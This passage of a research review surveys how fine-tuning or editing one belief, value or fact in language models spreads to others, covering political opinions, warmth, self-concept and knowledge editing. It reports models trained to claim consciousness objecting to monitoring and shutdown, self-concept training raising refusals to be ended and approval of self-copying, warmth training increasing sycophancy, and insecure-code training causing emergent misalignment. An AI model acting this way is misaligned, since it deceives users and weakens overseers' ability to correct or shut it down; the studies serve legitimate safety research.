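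Training on answers about music had effects at least as wide. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 conversational answers in the voice of a conservative country fan and 100 in the voice of a progressive who likes pop, indie and hip-hop. The first set moved the model to the right in all ten ideological categories, by 0.11 to 0.32, and the second moved it to the left in all ten, by 0.10 to 0.20. Another pair of datasets left out the political characters and contrasted a snobbish love of classical music with openness to everything. The open-minded version still moved the model to the left in every category, but the classical version had mixed effects. It moved answers about personal relationships to the right by 0.19, and answers about the environment and non-Western politics to the left by 0.08 and 0.10. Graham and colleagues suggest that this is because a snobbish music professor doesn't fit neatly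 on the right.

The tone of the answers also affected the size of the shift. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in ChatGPT's usual friendly tone without changing the content, the shift on criminal justice shrank from −0.32 to −0.11. For the left-leaning answers, it shrank only from +0.20 to +0.17. Perhaps the friendly tone keeps the model closer to its usual character, which already leans left.

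Some of the fine-tuned models also expressed extreme views. Graham and colleagues asked each model eight neutral questions, 20 times each, about what it thought of groups such as immigrants or topics such as gay marriage. The judge rated none of the original GPT-4.1's answers as extreme, compared with 28% for the model trained on right-leaning economics and 51% for the country fan model. The right-leaning economics model's extreme answers included hostile generalisations about ethnic groups. Training on right-leaning economics answers in the friendly tone led to extreme replies in only 2% of cases, and training on the balanced answers led to none.

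When prompts pushed the models toward extreme right-wing content, however, the balanced model scored 0.28 for extremity, the same as the right-trained one, while the original scored 0.09. The right-trained model also produced more extreme left-wing content than the original when prompted for it. So part of the apparent extremism is probably weaker resistance to leading questions, which fine-tuning can cause whatever the data are about.

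### When "balanced" data and control questions move too

The balanced model shifted significantly to the right in all ten categories, so the measured effects of left-leaning and right-leaning training depend on whether the baseline is the balanced model or the original GPT-4.1. On criminal justice, right-leaning training had the larger effect when measured from the original model (−0.32, against +0.20 for left-leaning training) but the smaller effect when measured from the balanced model (−0.21 against +0.31).

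This problem is worse in the replication on Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter open model from Google. Using the same training files, Graham and colleagues found mean shifts of only −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning economics. Balanced economics moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning data did, and scientifically accurate answers about food safety, a non-political topic, moved it by −0.03. On these scores, Gemma's rightward shift can't count as evidence that it learned right-wing economics and generalised from it. In the letter answers, however, the right-leaning slant did add to the rightward shift. Gemma chose the left-coded option 39% of the time before training, 32% after balanced training and 21% after right-leaning training.

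The food-safety experiments on GPT-4.1, described in the previous section, have a related weakness. Training on advice in the style of a wellness magazine raised scores on the control questions more than on the science questions, and the largest rise, 0.55, was in architecture and design. If the spread followed meaning, the science questions should have risen more than the controls. Training on plain scientific answers to the same food questions also lowered the control scores, by 0.27.

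The answers to these same 46 control questions hardly changed in the economics experiments. A reply about jigsaw puzzles can take on a wellness tone much more easily than a political one. But the substance of the replies changed too. When users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as giving up a necessary medicine, the wellness model pushed back less than the original, scoring 0.58 instead of 0.74, even though its training data contained no false claims.

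### Sports teams, documents and dinner times

In other experiments, the spread was weak or had no clear direction. For the sports experiment in the previous section, Terry started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and trained the Southern and coastal models on about 100 examples each. Each example contained only a question about the model's favourite team and a team's name. Terry then asked the models nine questions, fixed in advance, about how strongly they supported things like abortion or the Republican Party, on a scale from 0 to 9.

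The original model gave a single number with over 95% probability on eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread their probability over several numbers, including some far from the original answer. For example, both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always answered 9. Terry asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings and had a judge model sort the explanations. In some, the model defended its rating, but in others it contradicted the rating, claimed to have meant another number, or wrote nonsense. The coastal model was less coherent than the other. A changed rating that the model can't explain is weak evidence of a changed opinion, so these results shouldn't be counted as political spread just because the questions were political.

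A change that spreads to other topics without pushing opinions in a particular direction can also look like an improvement. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on Pew survey data, one topic at a time, to make its answers match the public's. The paper measures the match by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution of answers into another. For all but one combination of topics, training on one topic brought the model closer to the public on another. The paper attributes this to overlap between topics, since some questions about religion also concern politics or gender. But the model may just as well have learned something general about surveys, such as how rarely everyone chooses the same answer.

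The form of the training data might also matter. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares two forms. Training on conversations that state liberal or conservative beliefs changed the model's answers to direct political questions most and its answers about broader worldviews less, as one would expect if opinions spread to topics with related meanings. It also changed the model's behaviour on a task designed to reveal gender bias. Training on synthetic documents that presented claims about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses as facts changed the model's sentiment on closely related questions, but not on loosely related ones, and it didn't change the model's behaviour on other tasks. The difference could also come from the subjects, because liberal and conservative beliefs already belong to large bundles of opinion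 and views on unnecessary diagnoses probably don't.

The clearest null result concerns culture. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) observed that models answer some factual questions differently in different languages. Asked for the nationality of somebody with two passports, a model may name one country in English and the other in German. Manev used DPO to train Gemma 3 12B to give, in English, the answers it would otherwise give in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The training had no detectable effect on the model's answers to 50 questions per language about everyday choices, also asked in English. One asks whether empty plastic bottles go into the recycling bin at home or back to the supermarket for the deposit, as in Germany, and another asks what time people have dinner in Spain.

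The original model and the model trained on facts both picked the option typical of the other culture 32.7% of the time. A prompt to adopt the perspective of a typical person from the country raised the figure to 86%. The model had evidently learned the customs, but training on facts didn't make it pick the matching options more often.

That null result is limited because the training had little effect even on the kind of answers it targeted. On new factual questions, the probability of an answer typical of the other language rose by at most 11 percentage points in any of Manev's nine comparisons, and in one it fell. Even with a spillover ratio of 0.6, an 11-point rise would change only about three of the 50 everyday choices. The observed changes were one choice fewer for Bulgarian, none for German and one more for Spanish. Manev's experiment therefore rules out a large spread but provides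 little evidence about one proportionate to the small change in factual answers.

Manev also tried the reverse, training on the everyday choices and testing on the facts. This moved the factual answers towards those of the other language in all nine comparisons, and two of the shifts were statistically significant. A person's choice about dinner or bottles may be stronger evidence of where they live than their answer about a chess player's nationality. If so, training on the choices could bring out a whole national perspective, which then affects the factual answers too.

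### What separates the cases?

One difference is how much the training data reveals about the opinion or the person behind it. The economics essays give reasons and the country fan has a recognisable character, while a team's name provides neither. Many Southern states are on the coast, and people of all political views support their local team, so Terry's data contained very little information about politics. The two pairs of music datasets support this explanation. They share a subject and a base model, but opinions spread in a consistent direction from the pair with political characters and not from the classical music data.

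The second candidate is the form of the data. *From Style to Facts*, a 2025 study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that the models generalised facts much better from questions and answers than from articles. That agrees with the workshop paper's result for documents, though it concerns knowledge rather than preferences. In *Story Imprinting*, the characters' preferences spread from the spreadsheet stories even though these were narratives, which seems to be a counterexample. But the model wrote those stories in reply to requests, and each one showed somebody enjoying or disliking a task. Whether the data shows someone holding an attitude may matter more than whether it takes the form of a conversation.

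*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) supports that view. The experimenters trained models on first-person reactions that fit one of six beliefs, then tested them on five other kinds of question, such as general statements of the belief, ways of coping, and what the model notices and remembers. After training, three small open models chose the answer that fitted the belief 19 to 22 percentage points more often. The experimenters also checked whether the training had just made the models more positive or negative in general, or whether the models simply preferred replies resembling the training text. The particular belief had about twice as much influence on the answers as general mood, and its effect remained in nine of ten models after allowing for similarity to the training text. All five kinds of question concern the same belief,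 so this is weaker evidence about related topics than a change in opinions on criminal justice after training on economics would be.

Whether a change spreads also depends on whether the model already links the target and the neighbour. Opinions about taxes and prisons seem to be linked even without training. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), for instance, strengthening one belief during a conversation also strengthened a related one but left an unimportant one fairly stable. Manev's results show that such a link is not enough for a change to spread, since the model could adopt a whole national perspective when told to but didn't after training on facts.

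The last difference is the model. Terry and Manev, who found no directed spread, used open models of 32 and 12 billion parameters, while the largest political shifts occurred in OpenAI's commercial models. Chen and colleagues suspected that larger models are easier to shift, although Llama-2-13B moved less than the 7-billion version in some of their tests. When researchers trained an OpenAI model and a smaller open one on the same data, the preference spread further in the OpenAI model. In Chen and colleagues' results, the spillover ratio was higher for GPT-3.5 than for Llama-2. Graham and colleagues compared models trained on right-leaning economics with models trained on left-leaning economics, and the gap between them on other subjects was 0.36 for GPT-4.1 and 0.13 for Gemma 3. The training procedures differed too, so size may not be the reason. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on only team names would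 help show whether Terry's result was due to the data or to the model.

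## Does training one trait or value bring others with it?

An experimenter can train a model on taxes and leave prisons out of the data. Traits such as honesty or warmth are harder to separate, because a single answer about fixing a bicycle can be honest, patient, funny and respectful. Experiments on traits therefore find plenty of change beyond the target trait, but it is often unclear how much of that change is spillover and how much the trainer taught directly.

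### Fifteen values in eight models

Arora and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments. They pooled four public datasets of paired answers, in which a person or a model had marked one answer as better. They then used a small language model to list the values each answer expressed, and picked 15 of those values. Most are ones a developer might want, such as empathy, fairness and curiosity, but they also include deception and violence. The dataset for each value had between 637 pairs (violence) and 66,509 (empathy).

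Arora and colleagues then used DPO to train eight open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters towards each value. Three were base models, and five had already had some post-training. They gave the trained models 6,360 writing requests about 212 political issues, framed positively, negatively or neutrally, and used the labelling model to identify the values expressed in the replies.

Some values regularly appeared together. Models steered towards creativity also expressed innovation, those steered towards empathy expressed understanding, those steered towards justice expressed fairness, and those steered towards honesty expressed respect and transparency. However, Arora and colleagues' lists rank values by how often they appear, not by how much training increased their frequency. "Understanding" is among the five most frequent values in the post-trained models for 11 of the 15 targets, including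 violence, so its appearance after empathy training is weak evidence of a link between the two. The link between creativity and innovation has stronger support, because innovation makes the top five only for creativity and curiosity, but the labelling model may be using two names for the same behaviour.

There is a bigger problem with reading these lists as evidence about training. The models behind them had been trained towards a value and also had a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling them to express it. Arora and colleagues also measured the two separately. Averaging their figures for the individual models gives the share of replies that expressed the target value:

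| | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| Five post-trained models | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 39.2% |

Training alone had almost no effect on the post-trained models, which are the kind people use. They would probably have expressed most of the same targets and neighbours without training if told to. Training mattered more in the base models, but the comparison is uneven because the base models in the instruction-only test also lacked the chat format that the other versions used.

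### How much did the training data teach directly?

As a check on the labels, Arora and colleagues had two stronger language models look for the 15 values in the preferred answers. On average they found 5.3 and 4.7 values per answer, so a dataset meant to teach honesty also contains about four other values. This overlap doesn't prove that DPO teaches all of them, because the method learns from the differences between two answers. For a neighbouring value w, the relevant quantity is

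d_w = share of pairs with w only in the preferred answer − share of pairs with w only in the rejected answer

If d_w is zero, the data is neutral about w, and a rise in w is spillover. If d_w is close to 1, the data targets w as much as it targets the labeled value. Arora and colleagues don't report d_w, though their labels are enough to calculate it. For justice and fairness it is probably well above zero, since people who argue from justice tend to bring up fairness too.

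The labels are also much better for some values than for others. Human annotators confirmed the intended value in 38% of the sampled answers for empathy, 54% for curiosity, 94% for legality, 97% for deception and 99% for violence. They often mistook curiosity for engagement, because both show up as follow-up questions. If the annotators were right about empathy, most of the empathy dataset rewards something other than empathy. If they had stopped noticing empathy in chatbots, the rejected answers presumably contain unnoticed empathy too, so the pairs teach less of it than their label suggests.

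The contrasting values appeared because the steering mostly failed. Post-trained models that had been trained and told to be deceptive most often expressed transparency and accountability, and those steered towards violence most often expressed respect and understanding. Across all eight models, only about 9% of replies expressed deception and 3% violence, and a model that declines to deceive someone will naturally talk about transparency. Arora and colleagues attribute this to earlier safety training. The contrasting values are therefore weak evidence that a preference for one value can spread to its opposite.

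Steering did change how often the models refused harmful instructions. When Arora and colleagues tested them on 500 such instructions, models steered towards empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more than the originals did, while models steered towards violence or deception refused fewer. The models may have learned some of that drop directly from the training data. Arora and colleagues had swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 64% of the violence pairs and 62% of the deception pairs, compared with 48 to 55% for the other values. Most of the preferred answers in the violence and deception datasets had therefore originally been rejected, in many cases presumably because they were harmful.

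Creativity lowered refusals even more than violence and deception did. It is the better candidate for spillover because its pairs were split almost evenly and creativity doesn't imply harm. But the prompt also included the instruction to be creative, so the models may have treated a harmful request as a writing exercise.

Training on each of the 15 values, including violence, increased empathy and validation on a test of human-like language, so the increase can't depend much on the meaning of the trained value. Training on random pairs from the same datasets, with a neutral instruction, would show whether any chat training of this kind has the same effect. Arora and colleagues describe the result as increased sycophancy, but the test measures whether a model affirms the user's feelings and opinions, not whether it will agree with something false.

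### Warmth and agreement with false beliefs

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to be warmer also changes its other traits. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and asked them questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

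The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The rise was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. When the user added a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the gap grew to 11 points. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

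Ibrahim and colleagues' controls make this a much clearer case of spillover than the 15 values. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. The warm models' shorter answers don't explain them either, because adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before and kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. These negative controls show that the damage was selective.

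Arora and colleagues found that training for empathy hardly changed scores on the same two kinds of standard test. They contrast this with the warmth experiment, but four of the five warm models also kept their knowledge scores, so the two results are closer than that contrast suggests. The extra errors appeared when the warm models answered factual questions in their own words.

Ibrahim and colleagues' training data had some bearing on agreement, because their warm style includes validating language, and a model that has learned to affirm the people it talks to could easily start affirming their mistakes. The rewritten answers should not have contained such mistakes, though, and the researchers compared a sample of 50 with the originals. They suggest that warmth and candour often conflict in human conversation, so a model trained on human text learns to trade one for the other. Warmth would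 then bring agreement with it because the two tend to occur together in people, even though neither implies the other.

### What a model believes about itself

Training a model to describe itself differently can also change what it prefers. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to claim to be conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) reports that the models then objected to having their reasoning monitored, expressed sadness about being shut down, wanted lasting memory and more autonomy, and claimed to deserve moral consideration. The training data did not explicitly mention any of this. The models remained cooperative on practical tasks. As with political opinions, the effect was largest in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and smaller in the open models Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

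These wishes look more like the traits of a familiar character than logical consequences of being conscious. They go together in science fiction about machines that become conscious, and most of them go together in people. But consciousness doesn't imply any of them, and a conscious being could be indifferent to monitoring.

Ishikawa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train five small models on 90 questions about inner life, such as whether the model fears death, rewarding answers that sounded human. They also trained a machine-like copy of each model by reversing the sign of the reward, and used five seeds for each model and direction. The human-like models were less sycophantic than the machine-like ones on questions designed to provoke sycophancy, but did worse on a test of truthfulness.

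Human-like expression therefore went with less sycophancy here, while warmth went with more. The difference may come from the questions used in training. One of the ten categories was resistance to change, and it included a question about whether the model feels resistant when someone denies its opinion. Rewarding the model for answering yes gives it some training in holding its opinions, so some of its later firmness may be a direct result of that training rather than a side effect of learning human-like expression.

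Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, took more care to keep preferences out of the training data. They taught five open models what the word "I" refers to, using five different definitions and 1,200 short dialogues for each. One definition identifies the model with its weights, another with the currently running process, and the other three with its model family, its goal and its preferences. The dialogues state what would count as the same model and when it would cease to exist. A separate language model checked that no dialogue expressed or implied a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

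Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposes to end only one of these five things. In another scenario, the maintainer wants to shut the model down and hand its work either to an identical copy or to an unrelated system.

| Model identifies with | Change in refusals to end that thing, in points | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system |
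|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained) | | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |

Each version became more protective of the thing it identified with. For things it didn't identify with, refusals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, which rules out a general rise in refusals. The five versions serve as controls for one another, which partly makes up for the lack of a neutral fine-tune.

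Of the results so far, this pattern best fits spread by logical consequence. If the models already preferred to continue existing, and training changed only their idea of what continuing means, then a model that identifies with its weights should object to losing them but accept being shut down if the same weights survive elsewhere. That is roughly what happened. Another scenario supports the assumption that the models already had this preference. When configuring a successor, untrained models kept their own preferences in it 98% of the time, about as often as models trained to identify with their preferences (96%). However, the training texts use the words "you end", which already sound like something to avoid, so the data may have been slightly less neutral than its filter suggests.

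Hao and Ho consider their result on self-copying the most important. Untrained models approved an unnecessary copy of themselves 15% of the time, and the four versions whose "self" can exist in several places did so 42 to 53% of the time. But those four versions also approved copying an unrelated system 16 to 29% of the time, up from 0%. Comparing the two increases suggests that 57 to 83% of the rise in self-copying had nothing to do with the self. The models had become more willing to approve copies in general, which no definition of "I" implies. These results come from a single seed and from hypothetical choices.

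### From insecure code to bad advice

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes, which users hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't warn them about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Schreiber and Goldstein later looked for this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 12 open models.

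The original experiment by Betley and colleagues is usually cited as finding that 20% of answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that this figure comes from eight questions the team selected afterwards for bringing out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate of how far the misbehaviour had spread. Models trained on secure code didn't show this misbehaviour.

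Another control kept the insecure code but had the users say they wanted it for an educational purpose. The fine-tuned models then answered the unrelated questions normally. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that these models still wrote insecure code about as often as the others, so they had learned the same habit and differed only in how far it spread. The models evidently generalised from the difference between slipping a security hole into a stranger's program, which is malicious, and supplying one for a lesson, which is helpful.

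The educational request limited the spread but did not fully prevent it. When *Inoculation Prompting* added a system prompt in which the user claims to be teaching a class on cybersecurity, the educational models gave misaligned answers in a small fraction of cases. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4.1 when they put cues from the training requests into their test questions. A model can therefore pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers in some contexts.

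Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. In their dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

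### How is this different from spread between related concepts?

When a preference spreads from Latin to Ancient Greek, an experimenter can predict which related preferences should change and which should not. This is not possible when a model is trained on insecure code. Such a model can name Nazis as its ideal dinner guests, although a question about dinner guests is unrelated to programming and would have seemed a good negative control. The answers resemble the training data in conduct rather than subject. The equivalent in the tea example is a change in the model's preference about bicycles, which would occur only if the model had learned about a kind of person.

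Emergent misalignment also lacks an obvious opposite, since training on secure code doesn't make a model unusually kind. By contrast, training on right-leaning and left-leaning economics moved GPT-4.1 in opposite directions. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that initially behaved better deteriorated more when trained on insecure code. This suggests the training may undo some of the good behaviour learned in post-training, rather than only add a new preference, although these models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

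Training effects also spread less reliably between unrelated subjects. Political opinions spread even in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, but training on insecure code produced consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment grew with model size (correlation of 0.67 across 13 models).

Relatedness still matters in these cases. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, deceptive answers rose by 23 percentage points and misaligned answers on their general test by 13, which makes sense if hiding a security hole is mainly an act of deception. In the open models, 13 training runs on insecure code damaged truthfulness and only 7 damaged general behaviour. Reckless medical advice is closer in meaning to questions about harm than code is, and training on it made all 12 models tested significantly worse on the general test. The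 wider misbehaviour also appeared sooner, on average after the models had learned 39% of the medical task, compared with 93% of the coding task. Truthfulness is an exception, since it suffered about as often after medical training (in 58% of models) as after training on code (50%).

So the two kinds of spread may differ only in degree, and shared conduct may be one more way for things to be related. The fish-recipe example shows both kinds. The misbehaviour spread from cooking to money, which have little in common, but it appeared only when the context involved the sea, as one would expect if similarity of meaning determined when the model misbehaved.

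If a narrow habit is part of a broader disposition, removing the disposition should also remove the habit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes attempts to separate the two in a model fine-tuned to give reckless financial advice. None of the interventions substantially reduced the broad misalignment while leaving the recklessness in place. The paper attributes this to reckless advice being part of the wider disposition. But the experiment measured both on the same scale of how well aligned the answers were, so any general improvement in the model's behavior would also have counted as a loss of the narrow habit. Insecure code would make a fairer test, because a program can check for security holes without judging how aligned the model is overall.

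## What happens to related concepts when one belief or bias is edited?

Training examples contain information the trainer didn't intend to include. Model editing largely avoids this problem because it changes a single stored association, such as the team a footballer plays for. If beliefs and preferences spread only because of that unintended information, edits should affect only the targeted association, but in practice they rarely stay that narrow.

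### How an edit works

Knowledge-editing methods usually represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Lionel Messi, "plays for", Paris Saint-Germain. An edit might change the object to Inter Miami. ROME and MEMIT treat certain layers of the model as a lookup table. When the model processes the last token of "Lionel Messi", its internal activity at that position forms a vector k, the key. A weight matrix W in the layer maps the key to a value vector, v = Wk, which carries much of the information the model can then output about Messi.

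After locating the layer, the editor freezes the weights and searches for a new value, v*, that makes "Inter Miami" the likely answer. The editor then changes W so that the old key produces the new value. If d is the difference v* − Wk, the smallest correction that achieves this is

Δ = d kᵀ / (kᵀk)

and the new matrix is W + Δ. Multiplying Δ by k gives exactly d, so the edit takes effect. For any other text, with key k′, the correction adds

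Δk′ = a · d, where a = (k · k′) / (k · k)

If the two keys are perpendicular, a is zero and the edit has no effect on the other text in that layer. If they are nearly identical, the other text receives nearly the whole edit. Practical methods use more elaborate formulas to protect other knowledge. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, AlphaEdit, as allowing only corrections that have no effect on a collection of keys the editor wants to preserve. But no choice of W can give different values to identical keys.

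Editing one fact about Messi often changes the model's answers to other questions about him, because the key represents Messi rather than the team he plays for. A question about his birthplace therefore produces much the same key. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* reports how often this causes errors in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. After MEMIT edits, the models gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one on 70–75% of other questions about the same subject, up from 2–6% before editing. On questions about the same relation but a different subject, the rate rose only from 10–16% to 18–21%.

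Part of the problem comes from the large step size that most methods of this kind have inherited for finding the new value, v*. It pushes v* far outside the model's normal range. With the step size reduced from 0.5 to 0.01, the edits still worked and leaked less than those of MEMIT-LTI, a method designed to prevent such leaks. So the amount of spread depends partly on the step size, not only on how closely the model links two concepts.

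### Facts that should change and facts that shouldn't

Researchers used to test edits mainly on paraphrases and unrelated facts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that this leaves out the facts an edit implies. If Messi moves to Miami, he also changes league and country of residence. They called these changes ripple effects and built the RippleEdits benchmark to test for them.

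One edit gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Prince should then also be Carminowe's sibling, and the edit should still hold when a question refers to Prince as "Prince Roger Nelson" or the founder of Paisley Park Records. Carminowe's profession should become a possible answer to a question about the profession of Prince's sibling. But Tyka Nelson should remain Prince's sister, and his mother should stay the same.

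Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only test questions that relied on facts the model could recall before the edit. After edits by three methods, GPT-2 correctly answered 27 to 39% of questions about the edit's logical consequences and 14 to 39% of questions that combined the edit with another fact. The methods also preserved only 34 to 39% of facts about the subject that were unrelated to the edit, such as who Prince's mother was.

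When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models, the model had kept its original answer in only 20 to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or a response like "unknown". The edits therefore seem to disrupt related facts more often than they leave them unchanged, but the sample probably exaggerates this pattern. If it included facts that should have stayed the same, the model could only fail on those by changing its answer.

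Cohen and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They left the model's weights unchanged and put "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, before the question. This beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA. The models could work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, which suggests that ROME's failures were not mainly due to missing knowledge or poor reasoning.

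Damage can also extend beyond the edited subject. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) reports that editing a model's belief about one person's citizenship could make the model less confident about the citizenship of other people from the same region. This looks like uncertainty, rather than the new belief, spreading through a shared category.

### Have newer methods solved the problem?

Huang and colleagues measured both failures in five editing methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, but the model's answers went from right to wrong on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. GLAME, the best of the five, changed 68% of the implied facts and damaged 54% of the others. AlphaEdit changed more of the implied facts than ROME did (67% against 60%) but also damaged more of the others (71% against 66%). Damage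 was more common where the keys of the facts to be preserved were close to the key of the edited fact, as the formula for a predicts, although this is only a correlation.

Huang and colleagues' method calculates the new values for a fact and its neighbours together, and penalises large changes when a key resembles one that should be preserved. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, it scored 72% and 64% on two tests of preservation, compared with 36% on both for ROME. It also did better than earlier methods on implied facts. However, the editor first has to list which facts should change and which should not, and the method then edits the first group directly. The improvement on those facts therefore shows better planning by the editor rather than better spread from a single fact. The other methods in this comparison had the same lists.

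The test involved 839 edits made in batches of ten, so some of the damage may have accumulated. But single edits cause damage too. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports testing 100 edits separately, and the edited versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 correctly answered only 41 to 65% of questions about the subject's other facts. These figures cover only the edits that took effect, which were few in some conditions.

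Progress on implied facts has been greater, largely because newer models reason before they answer. Older tests have the model complete a sentence such as "The country where Messi's team plays is", so it has to answer at once. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* instead tested edited models with two-step questions in an ordinary chat. After ROME and MEMIT edits, the answers scored 52 to 66 out of 100 for agreement with the edit, compared with 3 to 6 for the unedited models. In Qwen3.5-9B, 57% of the answers after ROME edits received full marks and 24% received none. When the model answered correctly, it usually stated the edited fact first and then reasoned from it. The edit doesn't have to change every implied fact in the weights if the model can derive them while answering. The paper measured leakage only with the older kind of test, so we don't know if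 reasoning also reduces unwanted changes.

Without such reasoning, a model can fail a two-step question because it needs the edited fact at a later layer than the one holding the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing the same fact into several layers raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, to about 32%.

The unwanted changes seem to be larger for concepts closer in meaning to the edited one. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning by trying to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from models. They tested the models on about 353,000 questions at different distances in meaning from the removed topics. With all eight unlearning methods, accuracy fell most on questions close to those topics and less on distant ones. The pattern was nearly identical across four base models but differed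 between methods, so Rinberg and colleagues attribute it to the method. In contrast, the same training files shifted GPT-4.1's political opinions much further than Gemma 3's. The effects of removing knowledge and of adding an opinion may therefore spread for different reasons. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses similarities between representations to predict where an edit will have side effects.

An edited belief can also be shallow. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether implanted facts behave like genuine knowledge, for example by carrying over to related contexts. Direct edits to the weights, which are meant to change as little else as possible, generally failed this test. Fine-tuning on artificial documents that treat the fact as true often passed, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

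### Changing what a model says about a politician's opinions

Public figures' opinions are tied to supporting evidence more than most facts are. A model that has learned that a senator opposes gun control has probably also learned about votes and speeches consistent with that position, and editing the opinion doesn't automatically change what it has learned about them. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such cases in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* The benchmark contains 2,178 recorded opinions of 261 American public figures on 19 kinds of issue, taken from the website OnTheIssues. Each edit reverses one opinion, for example by making the model describe Kamala Harris as an opponent of higher taxes on the wealthy.

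The benchmark has four tests. Efficacy measures whether the model states the new opinion when asked the edited question, and generalization measures whether it does so when the question takes another form. Persistence measures whether it keeps the new opinion when a user objects. Locality measures whether the same person's opinions on other issues and other people's opinions on the same issue stay unchanged, as they should.

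A judge model gives most answers a score from 0 to 2. An answer scores 0 if it doesn't clearly state the expected opinion, 1 if it states the opinion without good supporting evidence, and 2 if it adds consistent evidence. For locality, the expected opinion is the original one. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| | Original model | ROME | LoRA | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
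| New opinion, direct question (0–2) | 0.04 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| New opinion, multiple choice | 0% | 95% | 61% | 46% |
| New opinion, multiple choice after analysing the evidence | 2% | 33% | 1% | 28% |
| Same person's other opinions (0–2) | 1.73 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Other people's opinions on the issue (0–2) | 1.74 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

After a ROME edit, the model nearly always picked the new opinion when it had to answer with a letter, but only a third of the time when it had to analyse the evidence first. Some edited models generated answers that contained contradictions. For example, one version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model generated an answer that described Harris as supporting an absolute right to own guns, then described a bill of hers to ban assault weapons.

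Reasoning helped the edits in the two-step questions about facts but undermined them here. This is probably because a two-step question uses the edited fact as a premise and requires nothing that conflicts with it, whereas a question about the evidence for an opinion brings up votes and speeches that the edit didn't change and that still support the old answer.

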